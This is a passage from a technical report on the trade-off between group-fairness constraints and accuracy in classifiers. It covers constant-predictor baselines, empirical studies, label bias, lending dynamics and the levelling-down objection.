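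Than also argues that strict fairness can require exponentially many examples, but this does not follow from the argument given. The argument derives a worst-case error of at least (1 − P(b))·c/4, where c is a floor between 0 and 1 below which differences in b's error do not affect the ratio. The learner's error does not depend on c, which appears only in the definition of the ratio, so c can be set to 1. This gives the strongest version of the bound, which holds for every sample size and without any fairness constraint.

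A third theorem is the same as the first but applies to a restricted class of models, where m is the lowest cost any model in the class achieves in group b. Here the limit may come from the models rather than the data. If so, a better model for group b would lower it.

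## What the accuracy cost has been in practice

In published measurements, group-fairness constraints have reduced accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to about ten percentage points. The smallest reductions come from yes-or-no decisions with two or three groups, and the largest from an image dataset with eight groups and sixteen labels. These figures mean little without the accuracy of a constant predictor on the same data, which is achievable without any model.

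### The constant predictor as a baseline

A constant predictor meets demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds exactly, and it needs no features or training. A fair model that is less accurate than the best constant is therefore not worth building. This baseline is harder to beat when one label is much more common than the other. In the Adult census data, about a quarter of people earn more than $50,000 a year, so predicting a low income for everyone is 75.4% accurate. A fair model with 76% accuracy would barely improve on that, though it would be a large improvement over the best constant on data where half the labels are positive. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the best constant is between 50% and 61% accurate for these two groups combined, depending on their relative sizes.

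It therefore helps to express the accuracy cost as a share of the model's advantage over the constant:

share lost = (constrained error − unconstrained error) / (constant's error − unconstrained error).

In the running example, exact demographic parity costs the group-aware lender a third of this advantage (0.09 out of 0.27) and the attribute-blind lender all of it. The networks that Zhao and Gordon trained on Adult lost much less at moderate penalties:

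| Penalty weight | Accuracy | Advantage over the constant | Share of advantage lost | Share of disparity removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 8.9 points | | |
| 1 | 83.8% | 8.4 points | 6% | 40% |
| 5 | 83.4% | 8.0 points | 10% | 83% |
| 50 | 79.9% | 4.5 points | 49% | 85% |

Mixing the unconstrained model with the constant, as in the upper bound on the accuracy cost, removes equal shares of the disparity and the advantage. A method is therefore worth using only if it removes a larger share of the disparity than of the advantage. The last two columns show that all three penalties do this.

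Zhang and colleagues came closer to exact parity on Adult. They used logistic regression without access to gender and set the tolerance at 0.001. Four versions of their method reached accuracies between 82.7% and 83.3%, with disparities between 0.004 and 0.007 on the test data. They measure disparity as the difference between each group's rate and the overall rate, so the gap between men and women could be up to twice as large. The comparison with Zhao and Gordon is rough because the models and data splits differ, but a nearly fair classifier on Adult clearly keeps most of its advantage over the constant classifier.

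The best constant classifier always predicts the most common label, so with m possible labels it is right at least 1/m of the time. On ENEM, a dataset of Brazilian college entrance exams with the scores in five bands, that means at least 20% accuracy. The same four versions reached only 27.5% to 29.6%, so these fair classifiers beat the best constant by at most ten points.

### Selecting a fixed number of people

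Many public programmes can help only a fixed number of people. For them, selecting people at random is the equivalent of a constant predictor. The precision of random selection, meaning the share of those selected who have the need in question, equals the base rate.

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) measured how much accuracy models lost when they were made fairer in four problems of this kind. Three came from projects with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from a crowdfunding site for schools.

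| Problem | Groups | Precision compared with random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail (Kansas) | Race and ethnicity | More than 4 times |
| Safety inspections of rental housing (San Jose) | Higher- and lower-income neighbourhoods | About 2 times |
| Support for students at risk of dropping out (El Salvador) | Students over the usual age for their grade, and others | About 2 times |
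| Help for classroom projects at risk of going unfunded (DonorsChoose) | Schools with more and less poverty | About 2 times |

Rodolfa and colleagues used equal recall, also called equal true positive rates, as their fairness criterion. They gave each group its own score threshold and adjusted the thresholds until recall was equal, keeping the total number of selections fixed. They chose the thresholds on one period's data and tested them on a later period, as an agency would have to do.

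Without the adjustment, recall in the jail programme was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity in the student programme was as high as 250%. The adjustment greatly reduced these disparities, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four problems. None of these changes in precision was statistically significant, but a test on a few time periods can easily miss a small loss. The small size of the changes is therefore better evidence that little precision was lost than their lack of significance is.

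The jail programme had room for 500 people. About 12% of the population returned to jail within a year, so a random selection of 500 would have included about 60 people who returned, whereas the models' selections included more than 240. In a first experiment with many models, the adjustment lowered precision by 0.0006 on average, which is less than one person in a selection of 500. All the unadjusted models had substantial disparities, so the county could not have avoided them just by picking the fairest model.

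The adjustment reduced accuracy only slightly because it mostly exchanges people near the cut-off. Suppose 50 of the 500 places go to different people, and those who lose a place are on average five percentage points more likely to return to jail than those who gain one. The programme then reaches 2.5 fewer people in need, and precision falls by half a percentage point. The lender in the running example has no such borderline applicants. If it must make exactly 450 loans, equal opportunity requires it to replace 58 of A's high scorers with 58 of B's low scorers. Each replacement lowers the chance of repayment from 80% to 20%, so the repayment rate among approved applicants falls from 80% to 72%.

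Equal recall can lose more true positives than this, even when places are scarce. In simulations by Bachmat and Livni Navon, with places for 1% of the population, it reduced the number of true positives by about 31%. The loss depends on how far down one group's ranking the programme has to go, and on how quickly the likelihood of need falls along that ranking.

Such losses barely change overall accuracy. If a programme selects 1% of the population and its precision falls by one percentage point, the overall error rate rises by 0.02 percentage points.

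### Group thresholds against other methods

Rodolfa and colleagues changed only the thresholds of ordinary models. Many researchers had assumed that more elaborate methods would lose less accuracy. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) tested this for equalised odds with 11,000 models on six datasets. Five come from the American Community Survey, a census survey, and have between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows each. Their tasks are to predict income, employment, travel time, public health insurance and changes of address. The sixth dataset is a survey of medical expenditure.

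Cruz and Hardt identified two errors in earlier comparisons. The first was to compare post-processing at exact parity with other methods at a positive tolerance. In the running example under demographic parity, the group-aware lender's lowest error is 0.290 at exact parity and 0.275 at a tolerance of 0.05. Comparing the two would make the second method look 1.5 percentage points more accurate, entirely because of its looser standard. Cruz and Hardt removed this error by writing post-processing at any chosen tolerance as a linear program.

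The second error was to compare methods that started from different models. If a new fairness method uses a better underlying model than the post-processed one, it can win even if it handles the constraint badly. Cruz and Hardt's remedy, which they call unprocessing, takes a fair model's scores and finds the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy without any constraint. This shows how accurate the underlying scores are. They then proceeded as follows on each dataset:

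1. They trained 1,000 models, made up of 50 versions of each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method.
2. They unprocessed all of them and picked the one with the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness.
3. They post-processed that single model to a range of tolerances.
4. They compared the results with all 1,000 original models on new data.

At every level of disparity, the post-processed model matched or beat all the others, within 95% confidence intervals. On three of the five census datasets, a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate scores. Some of these methods had apparently found better scores, possibly because they used more computation, and post-processing could then use those scores as well. The reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues, for example, took about ten times as long to train as the same model without a constraint.

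The result concerns equalised odds, tabular data and lenders who may use group membership. Tabular data favours post-processing because standard methods such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, probably estimate the true scores well. Cruz and Hardt suggest that this is why the known counterexamples to post-processing did not appear in their data.

Later comparisons support the result for tabular data but are more mixed elsewhere. Xian and Zhao compared methods that are not allowed to use group membership. Constrained training was sometimes more accurate than post-processing, but in most cases it could not reduce disparities as far, particularly with more than two labels. Part of its accuracy advantage may come from how the experiment split the data. On Adult and COMPAS, the constrained methods trained on 70% of the data, while post-processing used 35% to train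 the models and another 35% to set the thresholds.

In one test, they trained BERT, an early and small language model, to identify which of 28 occupations a short biography describes, with groups defined by gender. Their method gave the best results among the post-processing methods on this task.

The June 2026 paper *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* combines the two approaches. Its method prepares a model for group thresholds during training, so the user can later change the tolerance without retraining. When the user loosens the tolerance, people whose scores lie between the old and new thresholds get the decisions the model would make without the fairness constraint. The training therefore concentrates people's features near the decision boundary of the strictest rule, so that a small increase in the tolerance recovers more accuracy.

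The paper compares methods by the area covered by their curves of accuracy against demographic disparity. A larger area is better, but differences in area do not convert to percentage points of accuracy. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Dataset | Ordinary model with group thresholds | New method | Better of two methods that retrain for each setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.755 |
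| COMPAS | 0.760 | 0.816 | 0.841 |
| CelebA (photographs of celebrities) | 0.726 | 0.820 | 0.773 |
| UTKFace (photographs of faces) | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.888 |

Ordinary thresholds did at least as well as retraining on Adult, in line with Cruz and Hardt's finding, but worse on both image datasets. The differences on Adult and COMPAS are small compared with the variation between runs, but the new method's lead over ordinary thresholds on CelebA clearly exceeds it. For images, how a model is trained seems to affect how much accuracy it later loses under a constraint. A fourth method, which trains one network to accept the trade-off setting as an input, had the smallest area on every dataset.

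One of the paper's motivating examples is a company that must meet a stricter fairness rule after deploying a large language model. Retraining such a model to change one setting would be far too expensive. The paper's experiments and those with BERT use much smaller models, so they give only indirect evidence of how much accuracy a large language model used as a classifier would lose.

### More groups and more labels

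Each additional group or label adds constraints that the classifier must satisfy at the same time. Cruz and Hardt found that their most accurate model for predicting income had an equalised-odds disparity of 0.16 with two racial groups and 0.38 with four. Disparity is the largest difference between any two groups, so adding groups can raise it but not lower it for a given classifier.

Zhang and colleagues used photographs from CelebA to measure how the accuracy cost grows. They formed groups by combining up to three attributes (young, male and black-haired) and labels by combining up to four others, such as smiling and having a big nose. They trained an image network without access to the group attributes and applied both a constrained training method and a post-processing method. The criterion was equalised odds with a tolerance of 0.05.

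| Groups and labels | Unconstrained accuracy | Constrained training | Post-processing | Disparity before | Disparity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 75.8% | 75.2% | 75.2% | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 4 and 8 | 63.5% | 58.5% | 60.9% | 0.44 | 0.08 to 0.09 |
| 8 and 16 | 56.3% | 48.9% | 46.4% | 0.71 | 0.26 to 0.35 |

The accuracy cost rises from about half a percentage point to between seven and ten. Even these figures understate the accuracy cost of full compliance, because the disparity remaining in the last row is five to seven times the tolerance. With 8 groups and 16 labels, equalised odds compares 2,048 rates, one for every combination of group, true label and prediction. Some combinations of group and label are rare, so the estimates of their rates are poor in both training and testing.

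The same paper tested how much accuracy a lender gains by randomising. Under demographic parity on four datasets, the randomised and deterministic versions of each method differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, and usually by less than 0.15 points. The deterministic version was slightly more accurate in most cases and usually had a slightly higher disparity. This suggests that ties matter much less in rich data than in the running example, but the evidence is weak for the post-processing method because its randomised version is nearly deterministic by design.

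### Estimating the best achievable curve

All these experiments measure what particular methods achieve. Sharma and colleagues instead estimate the trade-off curve T itself. Their method is for group-aware classifiers under demographic parity or equal opportunity. It needs no features and no trained classifier, only each person's group and a soft label c, which is an estimate of the person's score. It works in four steps:

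1. Split the soft labels at random into two parts.
2. Choose a trial multiplier λ, and use the first part to estimate the group sizes and base rates that turn λ into a threshold for each group.
3. Apply the thresholds to the second part. Each person above the threshold adds 1 − c to the expected number of errors, and each person below it adds c. Estimate the disparity from the same people.
4. Raise or lower λ, halving the search interval each time, until the disparity reaches the target.

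The search is short because λ has a known range. Under demographic parity, its absolute value never has to exceed the larger group's share of the population. In the running example, this limit is 0.5. At that value the thresholds would be 1 for A and 0 for B, so the lender would reject all of A and approve all of B. The lender reaches exact parity at λ = 0.3.

Sharma and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with known scores, on images whose soft labels are averages of several people's labels, and on the Adult dataset with soft labels from logistic regression. They compared the estimated curve with four other methods. Three had higher error than the estimate throughout, and many were above the estimated minimum even where the constraint had no effect. Part of the accuracy that such methods lose is therefore not due to the fairness constraint.

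The fourth method, MIFPO, gave lower errors than the estimate under demographic parity. No classifier can do better than the true curve, so one of the two estimates must be wrong. Sharma and colleagues explain that MIFPO solves a substitute problem whose optimum can be lower than any error a classifier can achieve. MIFPO also came out lower on the synthetic data, where the true scores are known, which supports their explanation.

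The results on Adult are less certain because the estimate can be no better than the soft labels. If a person's true score is 0.8 and an overconfident model reports 0.9, the method counts an expected error of 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the estimated curve is too low. If the model cannot tell apart people with true scores of 0.8 and 0.2 and gives them all 0.5, the method counts an expected error of 0.5 instead of 0.2. The curve is then too high, and a better model could beat the estimated limit.

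The method's guarantee also requires many soft labels. For an estimate within 0.01 of the true error with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 860,000 in the second part alone, while the Adult dataset has fewer than 50,000 people. For a margin of 0.05, about 34,000 are enough. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the theorem gives sufficient numbers, not necessary ones, and the estimates varied little between runs. The theorem also assumes continuous scores, so it does not cover the running example.

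### Why the measurements differ

Two studies can report different accuracy losses for the same dataset because they impose different criteria. In the running example, exact parity lowers the group-aware lender's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points under equal opportunity, 6.5 under equalised odds and 9 under demographic parity. This order depends on the data. Differences in base rates between groups, which are large on Adult, mainly increase the loss under demographic parity, while differences in how well the features predict the label increase the loss under equalised odds.

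The tolerance also has a large effect. The true curve is convex, and measured curves are often even steeper near zero. Xian and Zhao give two additional reasons for the steepness. At a small tolerance, the method has to fit its thresholds closely to the sample, including its noise, and mistakes in predicting people's groups reduce accuracy more. Exact parity can also force a lender to randomise its decisions, but in an example from Cruz and Hardt, a tolerance of 0.05 under equalised odds made randomisation unnecessary.

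In Xian and Zhao's experiments, models with access to group membership were generally more accurate than models without it, and had larger disparities before any correction. After post-processing, their disparities were usually lower than those of the models without access. In studies of group-aware models, the initial disparity may therefore be larger but still easier to remove.

The reference model is another source of disagreement. The accuracy cost is the difference in accuracy between two optimal classifiers, so it cannot be negative, but measured costs sometimes are. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy rose in some cases under equalised odds on Adult, and Cruz and Hardt found that some constrained models were more accurate on test data than the unconstrained models. If the labels are reliable, this means the unconstrained model was not the best available. The same problem can make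 a positive cost look too small. If the reference model is one percentage point less accurate than the best one, a true cost of 1.5 points appears as 0.5.

Finally, chance differences between samples can be as large as the effects researchers want to measure. Friedler and colleagues reported in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (2019) that fairness methods are unstable across data splits. The problem can be serious on a small dataset. Xian and Zhao's version of COMPAS has 5,278 people, and they test on 30% of them, about 1,580. By a rough calculation, even if the two groups were the same size, the difference between their rates of positive predictions would have a standard error of about 0.025, so a classifier with no true disparity could show one of 0.05 by chance. For true positive rates, which use only the people who reoffended, the standard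 error is about 0.035.

The accuracy of a single model on that test set has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. Comparing two models on the same people removes some of this noise, as does averaging over several splits, but an accuracy loss of half a percentage point would still be hard to detect. The newer census data for the income task has about 1.66 million people. With the same share held out for testing, the standard error of the disparity between two groups of equal size falls to about 0.0014 and that of accuracy to less than 0.1 percentage points. Cruz and Hardt left COMPAS out of their study for a different reason. Earlier work had found serious faults in its data collection, including measurement errors and features that reveal the label.

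## Biased labels, and when a fairness constraint improves accuracy

So far, this report has measured accuracy as agreement with the recorded labels. By this measure, a fairness constraint can never yield a classifier more accurate than the best unconstrained one, because it only narrows the set of classifiers to choose from.

This argument assumes that the lender chooses and judges the classifier on the same distribution. Suppose f has the lowest error on the lender's records and g has the lowest error there among the fair rules. Then g makes at least as many mistakes as f on the records, but it may make fewer on the true labels or on next year's applicants. Neither can beat the rule that the lender would choose if it knew the true labels, so a constraint can improve accuracy only by undoing mistakes that come from the records.

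### Recovering the best classifier from biased records

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, give conditions under which a constraint undoes all of them. In their model, biased training data arise in three steps:

1. In each group, an ideal rule divides people into likely positives and likely negatives. It selects the same share of both groups, and each person's true label differs from the rule's answer with probability q, where q is below one half.
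2. Some records from group B go missing. Those with a positive label survive with probability β₊ and those with a negative label with probability β₋.
3. Each surviving positive label in B turns into a negative one with probability ν.

The records for group A are complete and correct. The two groups have the same true base rate, and the ideal rule is the most accurate classifier for the true labels. The lender may use group membership and has unlimited data.

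Suppose each group has 500 applicants, half with a true score of 0.8 and half with a true score of 0.2, so q = 0.2. The two groups have equal numbers of high scorers here, whereas A has more in the running example. No records are missing, but half of B's repayers appear as defaulters, so ν = 0.5. Of B's 250 high scorers, 200 would repay, but only 100 are recorded as repayers. Their recorded repayment rate is 40%, so a lender who trusts the records rejects everyone in B.

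Equal opportunity rules this out, because rejecting all of B gives B a true positive rate of zero, and the lender would then have to reject all of A as well. Approving all high scorers gives both groups a true positive rate of 0.80 even on the biased records, because the false labels are equally common among high-scoring and low-scoring repayers. Judged by those records, approving A's high scorers avoids 150 mistakes and approving B's adds 50, so the lender approves both.

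| Constraint imposed on the records | Best rule | Error on recorded labels | Error on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Approve A's high scorers only | 0.225 | 0.35 |
| Equal opportunity | Approve all high scorers | 0.275 | 0.20 |
| Equalised odds | Approve all of B's high scorers, 93% of A's, and 27% of A's low scorers | 0.325 | 0.25 |

On the records, equal opportunity seems to cost five percentage points of accuracy. On the true labels, it gains fifteen.

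Blum and Stangl's proof generalises this comparison. The ideal rule always satisfies equal opportunity on the records, because the bias affects positive labels in B regardless of what the rule predicts. The proof then shows that only two other rules can have a lower recorded error under the constraint: rejecting everyone and approving everyone. If r is B's share of the population, the ideal rule beats both when

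(1 − r)(1 − 2q) + r[(1 − q)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − qβ₋] > 0,

(1 − r)(1 − 2q) + r[(1 − q)β₋ − q(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0.

The bracket in the first condition is the number of recorded repayers minus the number of recorded defaulters among the people in B whom the ideal rule approves, divided by the number of such people before any records go missing. It can be negative, as long as the gain from approving the corresponding people in A outweighs the loss in B. The second condition is the same comparison for rejections. If B is at most a quarter of the population, both conditions hold for every q below one third, however severe the bias.

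In the example, where B is half the population, the effect of the constraint depends on how many labels are wrong. If ν is below 0.375, the unconstrained lender already approves B's high scorers and the constraint changes nothing. Between 0.375 and 0.75, the constraint restores the ideal rule. Above 0.75, the best rule that satisfies the constraint on the records is to reject everyone, which raises the true error from 0.35 to 0.50.

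### Which constraints recover the ideal rule

Equalised odds also works if the only problem is missing records, but it fails if labels are wrong, because B's mislabelled repayers count as false positives when the lender approves them. In the example, the ideal rule has a recorded false positive rate of 0.20 in A and 0.40 in B, so equalised odds excludes it.

Blum and Stangl give a counterexample for demographic parity with missing records. Suppose the ideal rule is always right and approves half of each group, but half of B's positive records are missing. The rule then approves only a third of the people in B's remaining records, which violates parity. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, nevertheless derive necessary and sufficient conditions for recovery under demographic parity, and this case meets them.

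The disagreement is about whose approval rates the lender equalises. Sharma and Deshpande's conditions are exactly those that follow if the lender learns scores from the incomplete records but equalises approval rates among all applicants. In the counterexample, the lender equalises them among the surviving records. When labels are only flipped, no one is removed from the records, so the ideal rule still satisfies demographic parity. In the numerical case above, demographic parity recovers that rule just as equal opportunity does, although Blum and Stangl call demographic parity inadequate for flipped labels too.

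The difference matters in practice because a lender usually has a complete list of applicants, even if it lacks their outcomes. In a simulation, Wick, Panda and Tristan (*Unlocking Fairness*) removed positive examples of one group from the training data. Two methods that enforced parity on the training data overcompensated and favoured that group, more so as the bias grew. A third method equalised the groups' average predicted probabilities on unlabelled data that did not have this bias. It kept selection rates nearly equal and was more accurate than an ordinary classifier.

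Instead of imposing a constraint, the lender can reweight the data, giving B's positive examples more weight until their share matches A's. Blum and Stangl show that this works if records are missing or labels are wrong, but it can fail if both happen. Suppose a quarter of B would repay, half of these people are recorded as defaulters, and two thirds of the true defaulters' records are missing. The recorded share of repayers in B is still a quarter. If this matches A's share, reweighting changes nothing.

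### Beyond the simple model

Sharma and Deshpande explain the recovery through the scores. If η is a person's true score in group B, the score in the biased records is

(1 − ν)η / (η + c(1 − η)), with c = β₋/β₊.

In the numerical case this turns 0.8 into 0.4 and 0.2 into 0.1. The formula preserves the ranking of people within B, so a threshold on the biased scores is also a threshold on the true ones. In Blum and Stangl's population, nobody has a true score strictly between q and 1 − q. Any threshold in that gap gives the ideal rule, so the constraint only has to move it into the gap. In a population whose scores fill the gap, a slightly misplaced threshold misclassifies someone.

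The extension to arbitrary distributions deals with this problem by allowing a classifier to abstain, with a penalty of q for each abstention. The best such classifier decides only when the score is at most q or at least 1 − q. If it satisfies equal opportunity on the people it decides about, and the two conditions above hold, then the fair classifier learned from the biased data makes the same decisions about those people. The theorem does not cover people with scores between q and 1 − q, which is between 0.2 and 0.8 when q = 0.2.

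Another theorem covers any class of models whose most accurate member is fair and stays the most accurate when the scores change slightly. It also requires positive and negative records to remain in the data at similar rates. If the permitted change is 0.05, B is a fifth of the population and no records are missing, the theorem holds even if up to a quarter of B's positives are mislabelled.

In the numerical case, repeated bias eventually prevents recovery under the constraint. If a fifth of B's remaining positive labels turn negative each year, 26% of the original positive labels remain after six years and 21% after seven. Recovery requires more than 25%, so it fails in the seventh year. Sharma and Deshpande also give a limit on the number of rounds when the amount of bias varies, but it cannot hold for every sequence they allow, since some contain no bias.

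### When the recorded labels are right

All these theorems assume that the best classifier for the true labels is fair. Blum and Stangl defend equal base rates by pointing to some alleged crimes that different groups commit about equally often but are arrested for at very different rates. In other settings, the true base rates may differ.

Suppose instead that the records are correct, and B's high scorers repay only 40% of the time. The lender has the same data and the constraint leads to the same rule, but the column of recorded errors now gives the true errors. Equal opportunity raises the error from 0.225 to 0.275, and 150 of the 250 people approved in B default. The lender cannot tell from the data or the constraint whether the records are correct or biased.

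Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, work out how far data can settle the question. They assume that the chance of a false label depends only on the true label and the group. If the groups have the same true base rate, it must lie, for each group, between

1 − P(recorded no)/(highest rate of recorded no at any x) and P(recorded yes)/(highest rate of recorded yes at any x).

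In the numerical example, the interval is 0.375 to 0.625 for A and 0.167 to 0.625 for B. The two overlap from 0.375 to 0.625, so the records are compatible with biased labels and any common base rate in that range.

Sometimes the intervals do not overlap. In one of Favier and colleagues' invented datasets, 71% of men have a positive label, including every man with a doctorate and no man with only a bachelor's degree. The men's base rate must therefore be 71%, while the women's interval runs from 27% to 41%, so this kind of label bias cannot have produced the data if the two base rates were equal. But the data are also consistent with a different explanation, in which men and women with the same degree are equally likely to deserve a positive label and a third of the women who deserve one are denied it.

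Missing records are harder to rule out. Favier and colleagues prove that any dataset is compatible with equal base rates if records can go missing at rates that depend on group and label. Even if the lender knows the data are biased, many biases fit the same data and imply different thresholds, so the lender needs outside information to choose among them.

Wick and colleagues argue that researchers often cite biased labels as a reason for fairness constraints, then forget about them when measuring the loss of accuracy. To measure accuracy on unbiased labels, they treated recorded reoffending in the COMPAS data as the truth and added false labels themselves. They also selected a subset in which both groups had the same base rate. The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate than an ordinary one when tested against the false labels, but they were more accurate when tested against the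 original labels, and their lead grew with the amount of bias.

However, the experimental design assumed equal base rates. When Wick and colleagues kept the original, unequal base rates, fairness lowered accuracy on the original labels when the added bias was small and raised it only when the added bias was large. They acknowledge that their conclusions do not apply where the assumption fails. According to NeurIPS's published decision on *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), the reviewers accepted the paper for its ideas despite finding its experiments lacking.

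These experiments show that a constraint's measured effect on accuracy can have the wrong sign, but they don't show how often this happens. Checking the sign for a particular dataset requires a better measure of the outcome. Favier and colleagues cite an American health-care algorithm that used patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Obermeyer and others found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score, because less money had been spent on Black patients with the same needs. When a direct measure of health is available, predicting it is a more reliable remedy than constraining predictions of cost.

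### Better data on one group

A constraint can also reduce accuracy because the features are less informative about one group than about the other. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) studies this case with correct labels. In its example, half of each group is qualified and everyone takes a test. Qualified people score 4 on average in both groups. Unqualified people average 0 in the first group but 1 in the second, so the test distinguishes qualified from unqualified people less well in the second group. Scores vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1.

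The most accurate cut-offs are 2 for the first group and 2.5 for the second. They reject 2.3% of qualified people in the first group and 6.7% in the second. If the first group's cut-off stays where it is, equal opportunity requires lowering the second group's to 2, which lets in more unqualified people. Dutta and colleagues then add a second test for the second group, on which qualified people average 2 and unqualified people 1. They compare the rules through bounds on the error. The exact error rates in the second group are:

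| Data on the second group | Lowest error | Error under equal opportunity | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 6.7% | 9.1% | 2.4 points |
| Two tests | 5.7% | 7.3% | 1.6 points |

The second test lowers both errors and narrows the difference between them. Dutta and colleagues prove that a new feature makes a group's labels easier to separate if and only if it carries information about the label that the existing features lack. Adding features is therefore not enough, and it also matters which group they describe. In the running example, perfect information about A alone raises the accuracy cost of equalised odds from 0.065 to about 0.12.

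Dutta and colleagues also prove that "ideal" distributions always exist for which the fair rule is the most accurate. In the example, the fair rule would be the most accurate if unqualified people in the second group averaged 0 instead of 1. The theorem supports the constraint less than it may seem to, because many such distributions exist, as the paper notes, and the theorem is not evidence that any of them describes the real population.

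### Decisions that change the population

Even with correct labels, today's decisions can change who applies tomorrow. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask whether a fairer lending policy can turn out better for the lender once this happens. Their model has three steps:

1. The lender sets a credit-score threshold for each group by minimising a weighted sum of its own loss and a measure of unfairness.
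2. Scores change. They rise after a repaid loan, fall after a default, and stay the same or fall after a rejection.
3. The same people apply again and the lender uses the same thresholds. The chance of repayment at each score is the same as before.

We judge which policy is better by the lender's loss and the unfairness in step 3. Each policy changes the population on which it is evaluated, so the argument that a constraint can only raise the error does not apply.

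Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 1 and a default costs it 5, so the lender breaks even on an applicant who repays with probability 5/6. If the applicant repays and their chance of repaying rises to 0.9, the next loan has an expected profit of 0.4. If they default, the lender turns them down next time and loses nothing more. The expected later gain from the first loan is therefore 5/6 × 0.4, or one third, compared with zero after a rejection. For applicants just below the break-even point, the first loan loses very little on average and the later gain is almost the same.

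Valdrighi and colleagues turn this into a theorem about "Rawlsian" fairness, which counts only the worse-off group's loss and never lowers either group's acceptance rate. The theorem assumes that disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point will, on average, cost the lender less afterwards if they are accepted than if they are rejected. Then, for every sufficiently small weight on fairness, including zero, some larger weight is at least as good in step 3 for both the lender and fairness, and strictly better for one of them.

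Equalising the groups' losses is different because it can also raise the threshold for the advantaged group. This constraint amounts to demographic parity if every rejection counts as the same loss. The result then holds only if the lender gains more on one group than it loses on the other, and the disadvantaged group does not overtake the advantaged one.

This extra requirement failed in a simulation based on American credit scores, which run from 300 to 850. White applicants made up 88% of the population and Black applicants 12%. A repayment raised an applicant's score by 75 points, a default lowered it by 150 and a rejection lowered it by 50. With Rawlsian fairness, every fairness weight below about 0.19 was worse than some larger weight, and at that weight the lender lowered the threshold for Black applicants from about 655 to 580. With equalised losses, the lender also rejected more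 white applicants, and its later loss was lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

The error rate is a poor guide in this setting. In another simulation, scores could only fall, and only after a default. A small weight on fairness led the lender to accept more Black applicants who then defaulted, which lowered their scores. The error rate improved because people who are very likely to default are easier to classify than people whose chance of default is close to even. When the loss function counted only the gains and losses on loans the lender made, the weight on fairness brought no improvement.

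The theorem covers a single round of changes and compares only what happens afterwards, so it leaves out the lender's losses on the first loans. It also assumes that a borrower whose score rises after a repayment becomes as reliable as others who already had that score. If the higher score reflects only a longer credit history, the lender may not earn the later profit that justifies the first loan.

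## Who bears the cost, and what the law asks

Two fair rules can make the same number of mistakes but affect applicants very differently. Under exact demographic parity, the group-aware lender in the running example makes 290 mistakes whether it rejects 150 of A's high scorers or approves 150 of B's low scorers. The first option halves the number of loans to A without adding any for B. The second doubles the number of loans to B without reducing A's, but 120 of the 150 new borrowers default.

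| Lender and constraint | Loans to A | Loans to B | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 300 | 150 | 0.20 |
| Group-aware, equal opportunity | 221 | 150 | 0.247 |
| Group-aware, demographic parity by rejecting A's high scorers | 150 | 150 | 0.29 |
| Group-aware, demographic parity by approving B's low scorers | 300 | 300 | 0.29 |
| Attribute-blind, demographic parity with a tolerance of 0.10 | 100 | 50 | 0.38 |
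| Attribute-blind, exact demographic parity | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |

In four of the five constrained cases, B gets no more loans than it had without the constraint.

### Levelling down

Philosophers use the term levelling down for closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off while helping nobody. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites Derek Parfit for the levelling-down objection, which holds that reducing inequality in this way is no improvement. In the extreme case, a lender closes the gap by rejecting every applicant.

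Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is common in fair machine learning. They observe that most researchers define fairness as reducing the gaps between groups while keeping as much accuracy as possible. That definition does not distinguish between raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. A screening model that detects cancer less often in one group can reach equal opportunity by missing more cancers in the other. Their evidence includes tests in which widely used fairness toolkits, including IBM's, reached parity partly by levelling down.

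The running example shows why optimisation can lead a lender to treat group A worse. Under equal opportunity, a lender who minimises error rejects some of A's high scorers, because approving B's low scorers would add more mistakes. This can happen without anyone intending to treat A worse, because the lender is only minimising mistakes subject to a limit on the gap between the groups.

*Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) reports a more severe case on the COMPAS data, with groups defined by both race and gender. A model trained to equalise error rates had an error of 0.38 to 0.39 in every group. A model trained to minimise the worst group's error had an error of 0.325 in that group and as little as 0.295 in others. The equal-error model therefore made about six more mistakes per 100 people even in the worst-off group. A classifier that used group membership could have equalised the errors at 0.325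 by randomising some decisions in the other groups, so the extra error must come from the restricted models or the training method.

Levelling down has also occurred outside experiments. Under a settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta introduced a system that reduces demographic differences in who sees certain advertisements. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced the differences that the settlement measures, but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities. The settlement's metrics allow this because they do not require the total number of views to stay the same.

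### When a tighter constraint hurts both groups

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, treat a positive decision as a benefit and measure each group's welfare by the share of its members who receive one. They track both groups' welfare as they tighten a fairness constraint on a linear support vector machine, a classifier trained to separate the two labels with the widest margin. The constraint limits the covariance between group membership and a person's distance from the classifier's boundary.

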